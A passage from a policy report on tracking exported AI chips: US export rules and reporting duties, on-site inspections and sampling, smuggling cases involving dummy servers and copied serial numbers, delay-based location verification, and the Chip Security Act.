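Operators have a reason to hesitate before applying for the new licence, however, because an application may give BIS evidence about their past conduct. BIS maintains that some of this business was already illegal under an October 2023 provision, which requires a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. It now interprets that phrase to include a company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises anyone who broke the provision to submit a voluntary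 disclosure.

The legal basis is also open to challenge. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of the earlier arrangements contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress described as expanding BIS's power to restrict remote access and that never became law. The firm also finds the rule unclear about which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. A court that agreed BIS needed new legislation could strike down the remote-access provisions. The licences for chips physically sent abroad would probably survive because they rest on older powers.

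### Reports on recommender systems

BIS exempts one kind of remote computing from the licence, "commercial recommender systems". These rank, filter or suggest products and content, as online shops and social media companies do. BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. To qualify, a company must design and use the system only for recommending, and the system must not generate text, images, video or software, or contain a model that does. A shop that added a model to its recommender to write product descriptions would seem to lose the exemption.

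Companies that use the exemption have to file a report with BIS. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the report names the Chinese or other covered company and lists the aggregate TPP that company receives and the checks made. WilmerHale understands that the exporter files the report.

This small report is relevant to a register of computing capacity because it records which customer is using the chips and how much computing power they get, neither of which appears in an ordinary sales record. It does not show that the customer is running a recommender system, because the chips that rank videos for a social media company can also train a language model, and the two kinds of work look identical on an inventory. If a company lies, BIS still has a written statement to compare with later evidence.

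### Five countries and the monthly reports

The second main part of the November rule covers physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. In reviewing applications, BIS considers the effect on national security, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely it cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Holland & Knight reports a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved companies.

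No licence is needed when the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent. An American cloud company can keep shipping chips to its data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor needs approval for the same equipment. BIS wants monthly reports in exchange for the exemption.

The supplier has to file the reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule mentions only "certain reporting requirements", but Morrison Foerster puts the duty on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, and WilmerHale puts it on the supplier. This fits the exemption, since the supplier would otherwise need the licence. The American company that receives the chips does not appear to have to report unless it passes them on.

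National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the contents. Each report must identify:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock code and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date

Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so suppliers had to report any late-November shipments by 1 December 2026.

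These reports should give BIS a good picture of where American companies are adding capacity in the five countries, but they would be more useful with serial numbers. If BIS learned that a supplier had shipped 8,000 B200s to a company's site in Johor, Malaysia, an inspector could go there and count 8,000 B200s, but could not tell from the report whether they were the same chips.

BIS also tightened its rules for the companies that make and package chips. They must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer comes from China or certain other countries. If the designer has neither approval nor authorisation from BIS, sending its controlled chips anywhere now requires a licence. This should make it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs made abroad.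 Holland & Knight expects the requirement to disrupt Israeli designers too, because only designers from certain allied countries and Taiwan can qualify as "authorised". Israeli companies will need specific approval instead.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. A company that imports such chips and keeps them in a Malaysian data centre does not need this permit.

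On 12 November 2026, a few days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia announced a law that would cover data centres themselves. The Vanguard USA reports that operators will have to disclose the GPUs they import and the power they use. Malaysia also expects a data centre bill in 2027.

Officials could use the power figures to check the declared chip counts. A site with 10,000 H100s should draw around 14 megawatts when busy. If a site that declared that many drew 30 megawatts, officials would have reason to ask what else was running there.

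The disclosure law covers only chips that the United States controls, which weakens this check. A data centre full of Huawei's Ascend chips would presumably have nothing to declare. At a site with both kinds of chip, officials might mistake the electricity used by undeclared Huawei chips for that used by hidden Nvidia chips, or an operator could attribute the power use of hidden Nvidia chips to Huawei ones. The limit makes sense if Malaysia mainly wants to satisfy Washington and keep its supply of American chips, but not if it wants to know how much AI computing it hosts.

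After the US announcement, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government tracks advanced chips and knows "exactly how they are deployed" in the country's data centres, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He offered to help American officials check companies in Singapore.

Singapore also shows that sales figures can mislead about where chips are. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures. Wong explained that most of the chips sold through Singapore go to other countries without ever entering it. A register based on billing addresses would list those chips in the wrong country.

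### Registers and conditions on a sale

A compute register must stay accurate after chips are sold, so that its keeper knows what is in a particular building today. Executive Order 14110 would have given the United States this information for its largest clusters. Of the duties in force or announced since then, Malaysia's planned disclosure comes closest to providing it, but how close depends on how often operators must report and whether they must also declare chips that leave. Singapore may already have such a register if its records are as good as Wong says.

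The licences, certifications, laboratory tests and customer checks in the January and November rules are conditions on a sale. BIS can use them to stop a shipment, which it could not do with a register alone. BIS also learns from an application who plans to use the chips and where, but not whether the plan was carried out. The rule on changes of customer is meant to keep this information current, but it depends on operators asking for permission that BIS might refuse.

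By adding up the monthly reports, BIS could work out how many chips each American company has received in the five countries since 19 November 2026. The total would not be a current inventory, because it leaves out chips received earlier and includes those that have since broken. The reports would also miss some moves. American export law defines an in-country transfer as a change in who uses an item or what they use it for, so a company that moved servers from one of its Malaysian buildings to another would apparently have nothing to report.

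Still, the supplier's reports would help with the balance test, because BIS would know how many chips these companies had received and could send someone to count them. The November rule requires neither a licence nor a monthly report for a sale to an ordinary cloud company in Japan or Germany with no covered customers, so BIS would have to start with the seller's records.

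## How can an inspector confirm that the registered chips are still there?

Suppose BIS sends an inspector to look for the 8,000 B200s in Johor. The inspector has to confirm that the building holds 8,000 chips, that they are B200s, and that they are the ones the supplier shipped. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could start such visits immediately, while remote checks on a chip's location probably need more secure chips first. The difficulty is access, because a data centre's owner or the host government may not want foreign inspectors in the building.

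### A visit, step by step

The operator first gives the inspectors a list of every chip on the site, with its model, identifier and position in the racks, and may not change the list afterwards. The inspectors compare the list with the maker's shipping records. They may find problems before they visit the site, such as a serial number that the maker sold to a different customer, or one that appears on two sites' lists.

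Inspectors then need access to the site. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes BIS's visits to foreign buyers, called "end-use checks". A specialist picks a shipment that looks risky and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits and recommends a rating. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or was not at its address. BIS can then put the company on a public list of buyers it could not verify, which brings extra restrictions.

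The 8,000 B200s would fill 1,000 eight-chip servers, which two people could count in a morning by walking the aisles. But the count wouldn't confirm that the chips are there, because a server case can be empty or contain older chips.

Inspectors also read identifiers. The box, the server and the chip may each carry a printed number, and software on the server can report the chip's number electronically. Inspectors should use their own software for this, because the operator controls the server's operating system and can make it report any number.

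The strongest test is a cryptographic challenge. The maker puts a secret key inside each chip at the factory, as Nvidia has done since the H100, and can vouch for the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. Someone with only a copied label cannot produce the signature, and replaying an old reply won't work because the number is new each time. The server should be off the network during the test, or it could pass the number to the real chip in another country. The test fails if someone extracts the secret key, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem for remote checks too. On site, the inspector can also time a calculation that an older chip would take too long to finish.

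These checks show where the chips were on the day of the visit. To monitor them afterwards, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install security cameras. Inspectors could also put seals on the racks that tear or break when someone opens a rack. Seals are awkward in a data centre because technicians often replace faulty chips, and the operator would have to log each broken seal and keep the faulty part for the next visit. Cameras on the loading doors would interfere less with the work and reveal less about the equipment, but they would be reliable only if the recordings go to the inspectors and the operator cannot edit them.

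### How many chips to test

Testing 8,000 chips one by one would take weeks, so inspectors would normally test a random sample. If 5% of the chips are missing, each chip drawn at random from the list has a 95% chance of being there. The chance that 59 chips are all there is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%, so an inspector who checks 59 chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check 299 chips for the same confidence. Dividing three by the missing share gives roughly the same sample sizes, 60 and 300.

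The size of the site barely affects these numbers:

| Chips on the list | Sample needed if 5% are missing | Sample needed if 1% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 59 | 298 |

Each chip drawn has a one-in-twenty chance of being missing, whether the site has a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. The inspector needs a smaller sample at a small site because the sample covers a noticeable part of the list, and each chip found present makes the next one slightly more likely to be missing.

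However, the sample has to grow with the site if the inspector needs to detect the loss of a fixed number of chips. In Johor, 5% of the 8,000 chips would be 400 B200s, and 334 are enough to cross the threshold in the November rule on remote access. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 334, an inspector would need to check about 70 chips. At a site with 80,000 chips, the inspector would need to check about 710.

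The model treaty described earlier is far more demanding. Its limit is the computing power of 16 H100s, and a single server with eight B200s exceeds it. To have a 95% chance of noticing that one server was missing from a hall of 1,000, inspectors would have to check 950 of them, so sampling is not much use for enforcing a limit that low. Inspectors would do better to challenge every chip electronically and then rely on seals and cameras.

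Chips also tend to disappear in groups, because it is easier to take a whole server than to remove one chip from it. Testing all 64 chips in eight servers is therefore little better than testing one chip in each of the eight. If 5% of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks eight at random has a 34% chance of noticing. It is better to test one chip in each of 59 randomly chosen servers, which raises the chance to 95%.

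The chance of finding a gap also depends on who picks the sample. An operator who picks it will choose chips that are there, so inspectors will find no gap however many they test. Closing a hall "for maintenance" has a similar effect, so inspectors should count any chip they cannot reach as missing. They also have to draw the sample from the list of registered chips, because a missing chip can never come up if they choose among the machines in front of them. To find undeclared chips, they can pick machines from the racks and look for them on the list.

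Substitutes are a worse problem, because the calculation assumes that the inspector will recognise when a chip is missing. If the operator has replaced 5% of the chips with substitutes that pass the test nine times out of ten, a sample of 59 has only a 26% chance of exposing the replacement. If the substitutes always pass, a bigger sample doesn't help. A weak test on thousands of chips can therefore be less useful than a strong test on a few dozen.

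### Copied serial numbers and dummy servers

In late 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips were getting to China. Nvidia then asked big distributors, including Supermicro and Dell, to spot-check whether their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Business Standard's *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up*.

Supermicro's recent inspections seem to have been easy to fool. Five people involved in smuggling said they had got past them, according to Asia Financial, which cites a report in The Information. Some customers had copied the serial numbers from servers they bought and attached them to other servers. Business Standard adds that smugglers sometimes changed the serial numbers in the servers' operating systems. These are second-hand accounts from people with a reason to boast, but prosecutors later described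 something similar.

An inspector who read only the labels would have caught neither trick. Looking for duplicates would not have helped much, because the original servers were presumably in China, where no distributor was checking labels. A cryptographic challenge should have caught both tricks, because the key is in the chip and stays there when someone moves a label or changes the software.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over a much bigger scheme. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the indictment alleges that the three used a Southeast Asian company as a front to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in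 2024 and 2025, and sent massive quantities of them to China without a licence.

*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, Chang has not appeared in court, and Supermicro is not a defendant. No trial has tested the details, though Sun's plea makes the broad account more credible.

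Much of the indictment is about audits. Supermicro's own compliance team began one in late 2024, according to Fortune (2026). *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports prosecutors' claims that, as orders grew, the compliance team put shipments on hold and Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped the front company's executives manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases to make it look as though the company had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. KEYT reports that Sun sent one auditor photos and videos of the servers while the auditor was away at entertainment paid for by the front company.

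The Justice Department says the defendants in an AI server diversion case set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, to deceive Supermicro's compliance team, including during an audit in August 2025. Some of the dummies were used again in a warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December 2025. Before the officer came, Sun and another broker moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and packed them in the manufacturer's boxes. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the officer was deceived.

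Switching on one server would have exposed the dummies. The inspector would not have needed a sample of 59, because if nearly everything in a warehouse is fake, testing almost any server will reveal it. But the stock was supposedly in storage, so it would not have looked strange that the servers were off. Inspectors who visit a warehouse therefore need to choose a few machines themselves, unpack them and switch them on, either there or somewhere with enough power.

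The other allegations call for different remedies. Supermicro stood to profit from the sales its staff were checking, so an outside auditor chosen by neither buyer nor seller would have been harder to befriend. Photographs are almost useless as evidence when the person being inspected chooses what to photograph. Visiting the data centres named in the leases, or phoning their owners, could have shown how much space the company really had.

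### What the electricity can show

A case in Taiwan better illustrates what power records can do. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung indicted eight people, including managers at the local offices of Nvidia and Supermicro, for allegedly selling servers illegally to China. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), staff from the two companies had to inspect the site before approving any order of more than eight servers, and the buyer had ordered 130. Prosecutors say the intended data centre lacked the electricity and bandwidth for them, and that the defendants knew this, hid it, and told Nvidia that the inspection had taken place.

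Servers of that generation draw about 14 kilowatts each, so 130 of them would need nearly two megawatts before cooling. Anyone who had compared the order with the site's grid connection could have stopped the sale without inspecting any servers. Only two servers from that order were delivered, but two more orders followed, and prosecutors say 74 servers reached Chinese buyers in all.

Power records are also useful once a site is running, which is the premise of Malaysia's planned disclosure law. A hall full of dummy chips would draw almost no power. If a site with 10,000 declared H100s drew three megawatts month after month instead of about 14, most of its chips would be either idle or somewhere else.

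Officials cannot work out how many chips a site has from a meter reading. If an operator removed 500 chips from a cluster of 10,000 H100s, full-load consumption would fall from 14 megawatts to 13.3. A week of lighter use could cause the same drop, and hot weather could hide the loss by increasing the power used for cooling. The operator could also replace the H100s with about 7,000 B200s, which would use roughly the same electricity and have about 60% more aggregate TPP. A dishonest operator could hide missing chips by wasting power on other machines. Still, electricity records are cheap to collect and would help a small inspectorate decide which sites to visit.

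### How many inspectors there are

The inspectorate is small. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, up from over 1,400 the year before. Of the 2025 checks, 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped. These figures cover all exports that BIS controls, so only some of the checks involved AI chips.

Export control officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. According to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), BIS had only 11 such officers abroad in 2025, and dozens of countries had none assigned to them. If that is right, each officer averaged nearly 150 checks that year, or about three a week, often in several countries. An officer with that schedule would hardly have time to test 59 servers at each site.

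Some checks are more thorough. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a company in Singapore suspected of diverting chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the department asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed the next month with Singaporean officials. Asking for the records first was the right order, since the inspectors then knew what to look for, but few companies will get this much attention.

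The 2026 audit examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, and its findings probably apply to chips as well. BIS checked less than 1% of exported items each year. Its specialists picked shipments by manually searching millions of records, some looking back one year and others up to five. Of 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting documents in the main database, and for seven of those the specialists could not find any documents, including the officer's report of the visit. Officers had rated 94 of the 676 checks "unverified", but BIS never added 15 of the companies involved to its internal watch list.

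BIS has since grown. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the bureau, Kessler (2026) says it has 25 enforcement officials overseas and asks for money to raise that number to 65. He wants to increase total enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and says the unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger". More officers would allow longer visits, but specialists in Washington would still choose where they go. The Inspector General found in 2020 that those specialists had no consistent method for choosing, and found the same problem in 2026.

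## Can a chip prove where it is?

BIS has too few officials abroad to visit most of the sites that hold exported chips. A remote location check could help them choose which sites to visit. The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server, because a very quick answer can only come from nearby.

### Timing the answer

Phones find their position from satellites, but satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. They can also be faked for about $200, according to IAPS's 2024 *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which sets out an alternative.

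In a delay-based check, a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip the same cryptographic challenge that an inspector would use on site, and records how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The message had to travel to the chip and back, and nothing travels faster than light, so:

distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur, but not in China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore.

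The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Using the fibre speed would reduce the limit in the example to 500 km, but this is slightly risky because radio links are faster than fibre. IAPS also warns that a well-equipped cheat could use a private cable to avoid ordinary internet delays. This could fool an official who assumed typical internet speeds, but not one who used the speed of light in a vacuum.

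An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows. If a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, it can no longer answer the Singapore landmark within 5 milliseconds. But the smuggler can delay its answer to a Shanghai landmark to 40 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km. A slow reply never shows that a chip is outside a country. Officials can rule out China only if the chip replies quickly to a landmark elsewhere, so they need landmarks near the chips' declared locations. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that very slow replies could widen the possible area to the whole globe, which would itself look suspicious.

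Precision depends mostly on how close the landmarks are. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested this on rented chips. They first timed signals between 30 distant servers and a chip that its provider said was in Sofia. The tightest limit was 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik. For a B200, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring internet delays. They discarded one probe that reported an impossibly fast reply, apparently because its owner had registered the wrong location. The other 168 put the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 km from it at fibre speed.

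The faulty probe shows that officials would have to check the landmarks' locations too. Even with good landmarks, the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres in Johor. It is barely enough near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came back in about a millisecond.

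A delay-based check confirms or fails to confirm a location that somebody has already claimed, so it works best alongside a register of where each chip should be. Apple's Find My, by contrast, shows where a lost phone is. The comparison between the two in El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), an account of an IEEE Spectrum article, is therefore misleading.

### What companies have built

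Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracks its own AI chips and others in its data centres for security. But Google controls both the chips and the servers that check them, and it doesn't have to prove the chips' location to anyone outside the company.

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a demonstration on H100s used servers in Google's cloud as landmarks. This suggests that governments could rent landmarks, though they would have to trust the cloud company about where its servers are. IAPS researchers estimate that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a matching total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the built-in software that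 would let chips respond to the servers. The upper annual figure is about the price of 500 H100s.

CSET researchers compared remote location checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. Inspectors would still have to find out what happened to the chips that remote checks flag.

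PC Gamer, citing Reuters, reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own location software, which uses its chips' "confidential computing" features, which protect data during processing. The software was optional and not yet released. It has been generally available as Fleet Intelligence since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The data centre installs an open-source program that reads operating data from the chips, without changing any settings, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program works on the Hopper and Blackwell generations and on Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin. It can confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are genuine, but not Hopper chips such as the H100. An H100's entry is therefore only as trustworthy as the server that reports it, which the owner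 controls.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). These companies, which specialise in renting out AI chips, will use it to show BIS which chips they have and where. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

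In its announcement, Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and did not explain exactly how it will establish a chip's location. It has also disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, or about one in 200 of the AI chips shipped by late 2025. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler could buy through a front company in another business.

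Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, the same conflict of interest Supermicro had. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports. Nvidia's tool could still supply the software on the chips' side.

### Decoys and fingerprints

A timed reply shows that whatever signed it is nearby, but it identifies the chip only if the secret key has never left the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Johor, which would answer every challenge on time while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen.

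Extracting a chip's key would be difficult. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that the key is part of the chip itself, very small and hard to remove. But Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They think that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might recover the keys. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to repeat the extraction 1,000 times. Extraction is therefore probably a greater worry with a government than with a gang of resellers.

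Tee and Happel suggest identifying a chip by its manufacturing flaws instead, because no two chips, even of the same model, are exactly alike. In their test, many parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. The maker would record many of these results before selling the chip. Later, a landmark would send the chip a random starting value, new each time to prevent replays. The chip would run the race with that value, and the landmark would compare the result with the record.

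Researchers ran the fingerprint test on 24 rented H200s, 10 times per chip with each of two starting values. A single new run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better of two runs, every match was correct, although with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5%. That would mean 120 false alarms in a hall of 8,000 chips. They have not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives shipping, heat or age.

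The more serious difficulty is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the signal's journey. If a smuggler could make the run finish 1% sooner, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, that would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. Shenzhen is only about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could return the correct fingerprint quickly enough to appear to be in Singapore. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem, which means their method cannot yet replace the key. It might be more useful as an occasional second test of a chip's identity, without the timing.

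Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, the time each part of a chip takes to reach different areas of memory. It distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but these are different products, and a smuggler would be more likely to use one B200 as a decoy for another. Chipmakers could also protect the key better. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes future chips with stronger physical defences, which would make location checks much more trustworthy but would not help with the millions of chips already sold.

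### Chips that never answer

A chip can answer a location challenge only when it is on and connected to a network. Smugglers mostly divert chips in transit, before they are connected. According to Transformer, a shell company typically imports them legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China. Those chips may never answer a challenge. An owner can also unplug a chip that has been answering for months.

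A chip may also fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as repairs, power cuts or unfinished buildings. Some owners keep their clusters off the internet for security. Without more information, an official cannot tell whether an unresponsive chip is stolen or broken.

A register would let its keeper notice when a chip failed to answer a location check, because the keeper would know which chips should be answering. A workable rule might require every registered chip to answer within 60 days of shipment, and then once a month at a time the landmark chooses. If a chip missed a check, its holder would have two weeks to reconnect it, produce repair records or show it to an inspector before the keeper counted it as missing. The first deadline has to run from shipment, or chips that smugglers diverted in transit would never be late. Owners of offline clusters could accept regular inspections instead.

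If about 80 of the 8,000 B200s in Johor were unresponsive in any given month, and not the same 80 each time, repairs would be a good explanation. If 400 stopped responding in the same week and stayed unresponsive, the inspector would arrive with their serial numbers and ask to see them. This would be far better than drawing a random sample of 70 and hoping it included a missing chip.

Someone also has to follow up on chips that don't respond to location checks. CSET recommends that one body, whether BIS, the chip designers or a third party, keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise a distributor could say that the buyer was now responsible for the chip, and the buyer might no longer exist. CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to its shortcomings.

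### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower and looser version.

The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), requires Commerce to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad within a year of enactment, so that it can reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*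 (2026) lists statements by the company as another option. Commerce could therefore carry out the law without timing signals to locate chips.

The reporting provision may matter more. Also within a year, Commerce must issue a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The rule must also cover tampering and allow a reasonable time for repairs. This comes close to the rule on silence described above, because a chip that stopped answering would eventually have to be reported even without evidence of smuggling. Much depends on how much time Commerce allows for repairs.

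The committee's text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every covered chip. This record would be a compute register for chips abroad. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory and that inspections should be random, since "periodic" visits could give owners time to move chips. Both changes would make the law more effective. Without the record, BIS would learn that a chip had failed its check but might have to ask the exporter where it was supposed to be.

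The bill is close to becoming law. Bloomberg's Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree, had approved adding it to the annual defence bill along with two other bills on chip exports. People familiar with the talks said the three bills had changed little. Negotiators had not released the final text but expected to do so within days. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests Commerce will keep its choice of mechanisms.

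### Feasibility, backdoors and loose wording

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But eight months after the association's letter, Nvidia ordered foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain. The industry's caution is more reasonable on the separate question of whether the tracking can withstand a determined cheat.

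Nvidia also opposes backdoors and kill switches in its chips. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a delay-based check does not need one. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch or "geofencing", which would stop a chip from working in the wrong place. The clause does not forbid companies to add these features voluntarily. It also does not resolve Nvidia's worry that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei instead.

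The most forceful objection came from Beijing, where China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia in late July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that American plans for location tracking were also on the agenda. Nvidia denies that such features would give the United States access to secure systems, according to TRT World. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the location check reveals nothing about what a customer is doing with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is".

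Burga's reply is right about the basic check, in which the chip only signs a random number. It is less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which sends operating data to Nvidia. Customers can read the program's source code to see what it collects, but not the source code of the chip's firmware. A government that distrusts Nvidia's firmware has reason to do so with or without a location check. Future chips might reveal less by calculating their own position and reporting only that they are in a permitted area, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes.

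Lawyers can object that the 2025 version of the bill called for techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day it became law, without naming any. A company might therefore choose satellite positioning, which smugglers can fake, and officials would trust false locations. BIS could prevent this by accepting only methods that pass CSET's four tests of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. So far only physical inspections and delay-based checks do. The 2025 version also set out no penalties of its own, but the committee's reporting rule gives BIS something to enforce, and existing export law provides criminal penalties for wilful violations. An attacker who broke into the system could still learn where sensitive clusters are, although a position accurate to 20 miles would reveal less than a register of addresses.

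A location check cannot show who is using a chip, and a criticism published in Tech Policy Press is that a chip's position means little without that information. A chip in Singapore might serve an American firm's cloud customers, or it might help train a model for a front company that answers to Beijing, and its replies to the landmark would be the same in both cases.

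## How can anyone check that registered capacity is used as authorised?

Suppose a company registers 10,000 H100s in one data centre and tells a regulator that they run a chatbot. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are there, and timed signals can show that they have stayed in the area. But the regulator still would not know whether the chips run the chatbot, or whether they also do something the company has not mentioned, such as training another model at night when few customers are awake.

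An auditor has to check both that the declared work is real and that it accounts for all the computing the chips did. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that checking only one of these is not enough because a company can cheat either by mislabelling work the auditor sees or by doing work the auditor cannot see.

### Adding up the chip-hours

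Compute accounting means comparing the work a cluster has demonstrably done with all the work it could have done. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 30). Suppose the company's records show the following:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available | 7,200,000 |
| Logged training | 4,000,000 |
| Serving customers | 2,000,000 |
| Idle | 500,000 |
| Unexplained | 700,000 |

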